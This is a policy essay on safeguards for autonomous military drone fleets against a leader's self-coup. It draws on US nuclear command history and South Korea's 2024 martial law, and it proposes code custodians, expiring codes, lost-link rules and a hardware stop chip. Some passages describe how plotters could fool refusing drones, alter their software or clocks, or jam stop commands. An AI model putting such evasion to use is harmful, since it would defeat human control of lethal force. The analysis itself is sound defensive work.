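Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists report of September 2025, traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper and says it rests mostly on policy tradition. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that one purpose was to stop rogue commanders. The locks and codes are there to prevent others from using the weapons without the president's order, and they do not restrain the president.

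The head of government still needs officers to carry out the order. If he called a command centre without warning on a quiet day, they would have time to ask questions. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. He thought an officer who did not get good answers should ask for more information before refusing.

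American military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. An officer who misjudges an order can be punished either way, and disobeying a lawful one can bring five years in prison in peacetime or death in wartime. Few people would know enough to judge an order to launch a nuclear strike. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know why the president wanted the strike, but a crew in an underground launch centre would know only that the order was authentic.

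CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021) rejects the idea that a president may legally use nuclear weapons however he likes. But the legal limit weakens in a crisis, when he can defend many more strikes as necessary. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worried little about a president going mad on an ordinary day but saw little protection against one who is erratic in a war. A head of government who wants drones over the capital would claim an emergency, so an officer holding the codes would have to judge the order when the legal limit is weakest.

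Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, likewise told officers to call him first. Neither instruction was binding. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) reports that Milley told the Speaker of the House he was in the "chain of communication" but not, by law, in the chain of command.

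### A second signature from an appointee

Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and lawful. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had earlier proposed that, except during an enemy attack, the defense secretary certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general certify that it was legal.

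Knight-Boyle objects that officials would have to decide whether an attack was under way before they knew which rule applied. She also thinks it is undemocratic to give unelected officials what amounts to a veto over an elected president. A defense secretary is a poor check on the person who appointed him. If the second key-holder died, could not be reached or disagreed with the president, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

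She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. Her objection to appointees applies fully to drone codes, but her conclusion depends on the threat of missiles that could destroy part of the arsenal within minutes. A president who wants to send armed drones over his own parliament faces no such time pressure, so a delay would do much less harm. She also sets a strict standard, a reform with no unacceptable drawbacks, which sole authority itself would fail.

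Kos and Gibbons studied every president from Truman to Biden and found none who had seriously considered striking first at another nuclear-armed state. They suggest that bearing the decision alone sobered presidents, many of whom were horrified by briefings on how many millions would die. They still suggest letting a few members of Congress weigh in before any first use. The sobering effect probably wouldn't carry over to drones, because a president who plans to surround a parliament with them expects to kill few people or none.

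### A president's coup in Seoul

In 2024 the opposition controlled South Korea's National Assembly, blocked President Yoon Suk Yeol's bills and impeached his officials. According to prosecutors, he responded by having the military fly drones covertly to Pyongyang around October, hoping that North Korea would react and give him a reason to declare martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave Yoon and his defence minister 23 years each for this, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

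North Korea did not attack, but if it had, any custodian would have seen a genuine border crisis and would probably have released the codes. A leader who can manufacture an emergency doesn't have to persuade anyone to break the rules. But a custodian that had to approve each flight across the border might have questioned the drones' purpose in October.

Yoon declared martial law late on the evening of 3 December. The law required him to consult the Cabinet, so he told six ministers and then summoned six more to reach a quorum. He started the meeting when four of those had arrived. He told the other seven ministers nothing, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The Cabinet could only discuss the plan, and none of the ministers stopped it. If ministers had held codes for military drones, one who objected could have blocked their use.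 But Yoon chose whom to call, and he would have made sure that the ministers with codes were his friends.

A leader who prepares a coup for months can first choose the defence minister who would hold the codes. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appointed Kim Yong-hyun, who had run his bodyguard, as defence minister in September 2024, and Kim helped plan the martial law operation that December. If the ministry had held the codes, Yoon would have controlled them from the start.

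The Defense Counterintelligence Command looks for spies and disloyalty among soldiers. Its head, Yeo In-hyung, had written a memo that covered arresting and detaining 14 prominent people and seizing the election commission's servers. The trial court found that the events of that night largely matched the memo, according to 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. If Yeo had held the codes, he would have used them for Yoon. If someone else had held them, Yeo's investigators could have arrested that person on suspicion of disloyalty.

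Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the capital's defences, to have Assembly members carried out of the chamber one by one, and Lee passed on an order to drag them out. Special forces under Kwak Jong-keun broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power. Yet the soldiers used little force. The court credited this partly to Lee's order that his men go unarmed, but mainly to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens who stood in the troops' way. Park An-su, the army chief and martial law commander, also forbade Tasers and blank rounds.

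None of these generals refused to send troops, so a general holding the codes for a drone fleet would probably have authorized its use. The reluctance that mattered came from officers and soldiers too junior to hold the codes, the same people a drone fleet would have replaced.

**The intelligence service.** Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon telephoned him that night and told him to help Yeo's command round people up. Yeo then gave Hong names to trace, and Hong didn't trace them. Yoon disputed this account and removed Hong within days. If the service had held the codes, Yoon would have asked its director to release them. Hong's refusal would have mattered only if the law required both him and the director to approve a release, and then only until Yoon replaced Hong.

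**Parliament.** South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demands it. When President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, some members climbed the fence to get into the Assembly, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted it before dawn. If drones had kept out 40 of those members, only 150 would have voted, one short of a majority. A rule that drones could not be used until the Assembly released the codes would have avoided this danger, because members would not have had to meet to cancel them.

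The Assembly was less united about removing Yoon. The first impeachment vote, on 7 December, failed after his party walked out. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. If cancelling a code had required two-thirds of the members, a loyal minority could have kept the fleet flying for that week.

South Korea's Constitutional Court had only six of its nine judges when the Assembly impeached Yoon. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, who was acting president, declined to fill the empty seats, so the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two judges, and all eight voted to remove Yoon on 4 April 2025. The process took four months, which is reasonable for removing a president but far too slow to stop a coup. If the court had held the codes, it would have needed a duty judge and a rule that kept its seats filled even when the executive refused to appoint anyone.

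### Punishment afterwards

On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, according to Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. Yoon maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition. An appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. The table gives the main sentences for that night's events as of early December 2026. All but Han's are from first trials.

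| Defendant | Office in December 2024 | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of counterintelligence | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the capital's defences | 15 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief and martial law commander | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of special forces | 9 years |
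| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | 15 years on appeal, now back before the appeals court |

These criminal sentences are heavy enough to frighten a future custodian, but he would face them only if the coup failed, and he would weigh them against what the leader could do to him on the night of the coup.

The judge in Yoon's case held that unlawfully declaring martial law was not in itself insurrection, because treating it as such would deter presidents from commanding the army in a real emergency. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the decisive act was sending the army to the Assembly to stop it from working. A law on codes could draw the same distinction, with the custodian checking where the force is going and whom it will keep out, and judges deciding whether the emergency is justified.

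The other ruling was in Han's case. The trial court had described the night as a self-coup. On 19 November 2026, the Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that prosecutors must strictly prove that an accomplice meant to subvert the constitution at the time of each act (한, 2026, *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*). By that standard, an official who hands over a code and claims not to have known why the leader wanted it might go free. The leader should therefore have to state the purpose in a signed request, which the custodian keeps.

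### Forces set up to watch the army

Political scientists call it counterbalancing when rulers set up presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside the army's command to prevent coups. In a 2018 article and her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin tested whether it works. She compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over about fifty years, compared coup attempts against rulers who did and did not counterbalance, and used case studies to see what the forces did during a coup.

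De Bruin found that coup attempts succeeded less often against rulers who kept a rival force as a counterweight to the regular military. A rival force makes it harder for plotters to coordinate, and its members have a reason to fight because new rulers may disband them. But De Bruin also found that creating such a force made a coup attempt more likely soon afterwards, since officers resent losing money and status to it. When the two forces do fight, a coup can become a civil war. Rulers who fear a coup are also more likely to create a rival force, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

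Whether a guard makes the ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coup attempts and how much it raises their frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attempts succeed without a guard and 30 percent succeed with one. The ruler is then safer with the guard as long as attempts increase by less than two-thirds.

This research mostly concerns coups against rulers, and a counterweight that answers to the ruler can make an executive coup easier. South Korea's Presidential Security Service was such a counterweight. In January 2025 it blocked investigators who came to arrest Yoon at his residence, and an appeals court later found that he had treated its staff like private forces (송, 2026, *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years*). When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside, which armed drones under the same command might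 not have done.

### A custodian without troops

A custodian that holds codes but has no soldiers is probably safer than a guard. It can't attack the army, so a quarrel with the generals is less likely to end in a civil war. It also doesn't compete for recruits or promotions, though officers may still resent having to ask for permission. De Bruin's finding about new forces is a reason to give the custodian the codes when a country buys its drones, rather than take the codes away from generals who already have them.

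Resisting a coup is also easier for the custodian of a release code, who only has to do nothing, than for guards, who must risk their lives. An official might be able to withhold a code even if he couldn't bring himself to order men to shoot.

A lone custodian can't defend himself. In 1991, Kryuchkov's KGB isolated Gorbachev without holding any codes, and a leader with twenty loyal soldiers can threaten the custodian at gunpoint. This is a reason to have several code holders in different places, at least one of whom the leader doesn't appoint.

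Even a perfect custodian would stop only the drones. Yoon used soldiers, police and investigators, none of whom needed a code. If his plan had included drones and the Assembly had kept them grounded, he would still have had the same reluctant troops. Grounding the drones would be a modest but valuable protection, because the leader would still have to persuade people to carry out the coup. That protection shrinks as machines replace troops, and disappears if the leader has a fleet whose codes he controls.

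### Machines that refuse

Events in South Korea also seem to strengthen the earlier case for drones that refuse unlawful orders. The argument is that people saved the country by refusing orders, and that a machine might refuse more reliably because it has no career to protect and no family that others could threaten. Forethought wants AI developers to put rules requiring such refusal in the documents that describe how their models should behave, and to have several independent groups try to make the models break them.

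That night in Seoul, Park's decree banned all political activity. After seeing it, the police sealed the Assembly against everyone, including its members. The proper officer had issued the decree, so a machine that checked only whether an order came through the right channel would have obeyed it too.

A machine programmed with the constitution's limits might have done better. Article 77 lets a president under martial law restrict the press and public meetings and take special measures concerning the executive and the courts, but it doesn't mention the Assembly's powers. That omission is clear enough to support a fairly simple rule, such as one forbidding drones to keep members out of parliament. The drone wouldn't have to decide whether the country was actually in danger. Orders to arrest a named politician, or to guard a power station while someone else cuts off the electricity, would be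 much harder to classify.

Enemies and plotters would both try to fool the drones. An invader could send them forged news of a coup so that they would refuse orders from the lawful defence minister. A president attempting a coup could tell them that the legislators climbing the fence into parliament were impostors. Soldiers at the scene can recognise a legislator from television, and they can also disagree with one another. When troops were sent to South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024, some broke windows and others hung back. If 600 drones run the same model, they will probably all make the same judgement, so a deception that fooled one would probably fool them all.

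A refusal rule built into the drones has one clear advantage over a code lock, because it still works after the custodian has made a mistake. If North Korea had answered Yoon's provocation and the Assembly had released the codes for a border war, the lock could not have stopped him from sending the drones to Seoul instead, but the rule could still have kept them out of parliament.

A rule built into the software doesn't remove the need for a custodian, because whoever signs the software can change the rule, just as he can remove a code lock. Forethought describes a popular president who has AI systems installed throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his instructions first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the judiciary lets him go ahead. A head of government who controls the signing key could make a drone fleet put his instructions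 first a year before his coup, in what looked like a routine update.

Sealing the rule in a chip would mean recalling the fleet to fix any mistake, as it would for the code check, so it seems better to let the rule change slowly and in public. The drones could accept ordinary updates signed by the air force and one other party, but accept changes to the refusal rules only if parliament and a court had signed them and 60 days had passed since publication. A president could still press for a change, but the opposition would be able to see it 60 days before it took effect. Testers would also have to check that ordinary updates don't accidentally weaken the refusal, since retraining a model for one purpose can change how it behaves in other situations.

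## Can autonomous forces wait for an outside institution's approval?

The other main disagreement about custody is about time. Many officers say that a ministry, court or parliament can't answer as fast as modern attacks require. They are plainly right about single shots, but the argument is much weaker for launching a whole fleet, sending it inland or changing its software, because those decisions allow more time.

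### The case against waiting

An operator who must approve every attack needs a working radio link, time to decide and attention to spare. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front in which movement is close to suicidal. Jammers there routinely cut drones off from their operators, so the operator's part often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact.

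Speed and numbers make it harder to wait for approval. An attack drone flying at 40 metres a second arrives 50 seconds after radar detects it 2 kilometres away. If 100 such drones come together and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, he can check only two before the first one hits.

Navies and air-defence crews have long let some weapons fire without approving each shot. The captain of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system chooses a set of rules beforehand and lets the system fire within them. These older weapons follow fixed "if-then" instructions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, so engineers can in principle specify everything the weapons will do, which nobody can promise for a drone that runs on machine learning.

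Carey says that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Witnesses made a similar point to Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026, according to Military Times. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes and that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A judge or ministry official approving shots from the capital would know even less than the operator.

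The hearing also opened with a case in which a few seconds were enough for a soldier to judge correctly. In Kirkuk in 2004, Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could judge this because he was at the scene, where a distant custodian of the codes would not be.

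Attackers also set some of their own deadlines. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. American military investigators thought US forces had probably fired it, and House Democrats have asked whether AI helped pick the target. The United States and Israel had decided when to start the strikes, so they did not have to choose their targets in seconds.

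An enemy can also destroy the custodian at the start of a war. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), explain why naming successors doesn't fully solve this problem for nuclear weapons. The legal line of succession is slow, few of the people in it know the war plans, and a president who regains contact may find that somebody else is already giving orders. A custodian of drone codes with deputies in several cities would face the same confusion.

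American nuclear commanders measure something close to paralysis risk. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out in time, including unlocking the weapon. On one radio link, between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 percent connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and less than 96 percent as unacceptable. A drone code that had to pass through three independent links, each working 96 percent of the time, would arrive only 88 percent of the time. A single custodian who is out of reach 5 percent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, would fall below the 96 percent minimum even with perfect radios.

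### Permission given in advance

The United States dealt with this problem through prior authorization, which is permission given in advance for stated circumstances so that commanders don't have to request a code at the time. In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian told President Eisenhower that nuclear air-defence crews needed it because the minutes after radar detected a bomber would be too hectic for anyone to ask the White House. Eisenhower agreed in April 1956. In May 1957 he signed a much wider authorization, which took effect only after he approved detailed instructions in late 1959.

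Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that commanders were authorized in advance to answer with nuclear weapons. They included a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine launching missiles at it, and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among the commanders with this authority. An attack on forces abroad didn't have to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks had overrun the Americans in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

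Some commanders had more freedom than others. According to a 1964 White House summary released to the National Security Archive, they could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to fire, without consulting anyone. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president, as long as their command could survive the delay. If the Soviet Union had attacked only American forces overseas, they could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory. An early draft, described in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* from The President and the Bomb, allowed commanders to use only the weapons necessary, against only the military targets necessary, and required an immediate report to the president.

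Under the order in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, Strategic Air Command's permission was effective "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or his successor. Kennedy left the policy in place, and Johnson approved nearly identical instructions in 1964. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the policy, but unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (1998) said that parts still existed. Outsiders don't know whether any remain.

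Feaver and Geers give good reasons for the policy. It cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive a nuclear war. It kept the commander's actions legal, and a president could make it as narrow as he liked.

### How the centre lost control

The policy's main weakness was that a coded lock can't enforce it. A commander who may have to fire without hearing from Washington must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. As Feaver and Geers put it, he must therefore be able to make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. Under the policy, the president's control depended on the integrity of a few officers.

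It was also hard to keep the number of those officers small. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions and worried that they would pass the authority down. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, did pass it down. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and his subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii. These outages formally met a condition for using the authority that was meant for the first hour of a nuclear war.

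The definition of an attack was loose too. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft in 1958 and noted that one submarine trying to slip into a major American harbour would count as an attack. Commanders could also assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might come from a country in the Middle East. He also saw that "defence" against long-range weapons could reach into Soviet territory and become hard to tell from retaliation.

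Advance permission also affected what the forces bought. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs wanted air defences around Florida to use only conventional warheads. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the air-defence commander, General John Gerhart, replied that most Nike-Hercules missile units had none. A check found two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. The Chiefs got a conventional battalion to Florida, but elsewhere the government had almost lost the option of using conventional warheads.

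Bruce Blair wrote that the Clinton administration quietly cut back the advance permissions around 1993 but left the codes in military hands. If that is right, the commanders could still launch after losing the authority to do so. A president can cancel that authority with a memo much more easily than he can recover every copy of a code.

No commander is known to have used the permission, but many people could have attempted an unauthorized launch. For drones, a bigger worry is that plotters could create the condition that triggers the permission. When the KGB cut Gorbachev's telephone lines at Foros in August 1991, a rule like Eisenhower's, which lets commanders act when the president can't be reached, would have helped the plotters unlock a drone fleet. Drone permissions should therefore depend on something harder to arrange, such as several radars recording aircraft crossing the border.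 Even that wouldn't stop a leader who provokes a real attack, as prosecutors say Yoon tried to do.

Feaver and Geers think the case for advance permission is stronger for defensive weapons, partly because nuclear air-defence missiles would explode mainly over North America, with less risk of escalation. This reasoning partly reverses for drones, because armed flights over a country's own territory are less likely to start a war but are also what a coup would need.

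### Five decisions for a border fleet

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state at some point gives lower commanders the ability to use its weapons, and that the question is when. For drones, that point can differ from one decision to the next. Suppose the country with 600 drones posts 200 of them along the border with a hostile neighbour. The times below are estimates for this invented fleet.

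| Decision | Time available | Who could act in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve one shot | Seconds | The drone, under rules set beforehand, or an operator with a working link |
| Open a mission in one sector | Minutes to hours | The local commander, or a ministry duty officer if the line is open |
| Activate all 200 drones | Under an hour in a surprise attack, days or weeks if enemy troops gather first | Duty officers of several key holders; a committee of legislators in a few hours; parliament in days |
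| Allow armed flights deeper inside the country | Hours | A duty judge and a legislative committee |
| Change the software | Days, or one night for an urgent fix | Several institutions with engineers on call |

No outside institution belongs in the first row. An outside institution can influence those shots only by approving rules beforehand, such as which kinds of target the drones may attack.

For missions, Carey proposes that commanders divide a map of the battlefield into cells, each with a risk rating, a limit on how much the drones may do alone, and an expiry time. A drone would carry the map on board and change its behaviour when it entered a new cell, without needing a radio. An empty field might allow independent attacks for six hours, while a cell containing a hospital would allow them only for better-tested drones, or require an operator. Carey would leave the map to commanders,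 but a government could add an outer boundary signed by the custodian. A commander could then redraw the cells inside the boundary as often as he liked without calling the capital during a battle, but he could not extend the boundary itself.

An outside custodian is most useful when the full force is to be activated, but the time available for approval is also least certain then. An army massing for an invasion usually gives days of warning, during which parliament could release the codes, but a missile attack at 3 a.m. does not. The country could keep 40 of its 200 drones active at all times under a standing permission and require approval for the other 160. If the custodian were paralyzed, the country would lose the use of most of the fleet but could still make a first response. Forty is also fewer than the 60 drones that were enough to seize the capital in the earlier example, which fits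 Forethought's rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Flights inside the country need limits because the fighting won't stop at the border. The custodian could approve flights in advance over a strip 25 kilometres deep, the same depth as the belt in Ukraine. An armoured column advancing 40 kilometres a day would take 15 hours to cross it, which is long enough to reach a judge. This works badly for a country like South Korea, whose capital is only about 50 kilometres from the border.

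Enemy troops could also land by helicopter near the capital on the first morning of a war, as Russian troops did at Hostomel, outside Kyiv, in February 2022. To defend against this, the country could give some drones standing permission to fly anywhere but attack only aircraft. These drones would be of little use for surrounding a parliament, as long as the limit on targets was built into them and commanders couldn't remove it.

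Software changes allow the most time for outside approval. Even an overnight fix for a new kind of jamming leaves hours for a second institution to test and sign it. Anyone who argues that software changes are too urgent for outside approval should have to identify an attack that lasts less than a night and needs new software to stop it.

### Codes that run out

Authorization codes with an expiry date let drones keep fighting for a limited time after the custodian is destroyed. Suppose the custodian issues codes that last 72 hours and replaces them every 24. If a missile destroys the ministry, the drones can still fly for between 48 and 72 hours, depending on when the last codes arrived. That is enough time for the surviving key holders to find one another and issue new codes.

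Codes that last 48 to 72 hours would also work that long for a disloyal general. South Korea's martial law lasted about six hours and the Soviet coup about three days, so 72-hour codes could have covered nearly all of either. Six-hour codes, replaced every two hours, would stop working for a plotter much sooner. But an invader who had destroyed the custodian would need to wait only six hours for the defender's fleet to land.

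Where a code lets forces operate matters more than how long it lasts. Codes for the border strip can last three days, because 200 drones programmed to stay there can't threaten a distant capital. Codes for inland flights can last two hours. The border codes should last no longer than the custodian needs to recover from an attack, a period it can measure in exercises.

Expiry depends on the drone tracking the time and its position. Carey notes that an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's movement with internal sensors, keep working under jamming, though the position estimate drifts. He would bar a drone from acting alone in any cell where its position estimate is too uncertain. Builders would also need to ensure that no radio signal or mechanic can turn the clock back, or a plotter could use an expired code indefinitely.

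### What a drone does when contact is lost

Designers have to choose what a drone does when it loses its communications link, and each choice gives an advantage to someone who cuts that link on purpose.

| The drone's response | What an invader gains by jamming | What a plotter gains by cutting the links |
|---|---|---|
| Gains wider permission | Little | A fleet with fewer limits |
| Keeps its last permission until it expires | Protection from new orders | Whatever that permission allowed |
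| Keeps flying but can't attack | Safety wherever the jammer reaches | The loyal drones can't shoot |
| Returns and lands | An open border | The loyal drones are gone |

The first response is the closest to Eisenhower's rule, but it seems the worst for drones. The second suits the border strip, where an invader will certainly jam communications and geography already limits the damage. The third is better inland, where mistakenly attacking a crowd is worse than failing to attack. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, supports a similar default for grave actions in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The system would abort if approval did not come within a limited time, and a mechanism outside the AI would enforce this so that nobody could persuade the AI to proceed without approval.

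In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a drone that loses its link and its satellite position, correctly stops attacking, and then receives one clean signal. If that signal restores full permission, an enemy can decide when the drone may shoot by switching a jammer on and off, and pulses are cheaper and harder to locate than constant jamming. Oktenli's rule is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The drone would lose a permission at the first failure and regain it only after good data had lasted for some time, independent sensors agreed, or an operator confirmed it.

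He takes seriously the objection that an enemy will jam constantly to create a safe area. He answers that a drone without permission to attack can still navigate, track a target or relay messages, and that combined readings from several onboard sensors might justify some attacks without radio contact. This would shrink the enemy's safe area but probably not remove it. His articles offer designs without test results, so how much protection jamming would still give the enemy is unknown.

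### The off-switch

The remote off-switch that Forethought suggested in 2025 could be a separate chip that controls power to the motors and accepts only a signed stop command. If the switch were part of the AI's own software, whoever had corrupted the AI could have corrupted the switch too.

Stopping autonomous forces should need fewer approvals than starting them. The inhibit codes of the Minuteman crews already work this way. Published proposals for drones seem to leave the number of approvals open. Suppose a head of government controls three of the five key holders from the earlier example. If a stop needs three signatures, the other two can't ground his fleet. If it needs two, they can ground it whenever both are reachable, which is about 90 percent of the time if each is out of reach 5 percent of the time. If it needs only one, they can ground it whenever either is reachable, which is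 99.75 percent of the time.

Making the forces easier to stop also makes it easier for a plotter or an enemy to stop them. If there are five key holders and they have an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each one, the chance of capturing at least one is 41 percent, and the chance of capturing at least two is 8.1 percent. An invader with a stolen stop key could ground the whole border fleet minutes before his tanks moved. A plotter who controlled one supplier's 200 drones could use a stolen key to stop the other 400, which were supposed to resist him.

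To reduce this danger, a stop signed by one holder could last only two hours and apply only outside the border strip. It would not help an invader at the border, but it would halt a march on the capital while the other holders are woken. Any longer stop, or one that includes the border, would need three signatures. Each holder should also have to wait a day before using the short stop again. Otherwise, a thief with one key could repeat it every two hours.

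The chip would also have to ground a drone safely. If the drone cuts its motors over a town, it will crash there, and if it lands behind enemy lines, the enemy can capture its software. The chip would therefore have to let the drone fly home first, which means relying on the navigation software for a few more minutes.

A plotter who expects a stop command can block it by jamming his own drones or removing their receivers. Authorization codes expire without any message, so drones that can't receive commands will still be grounded when their last code runs out, as long as nobody has altered the lock or the clock.
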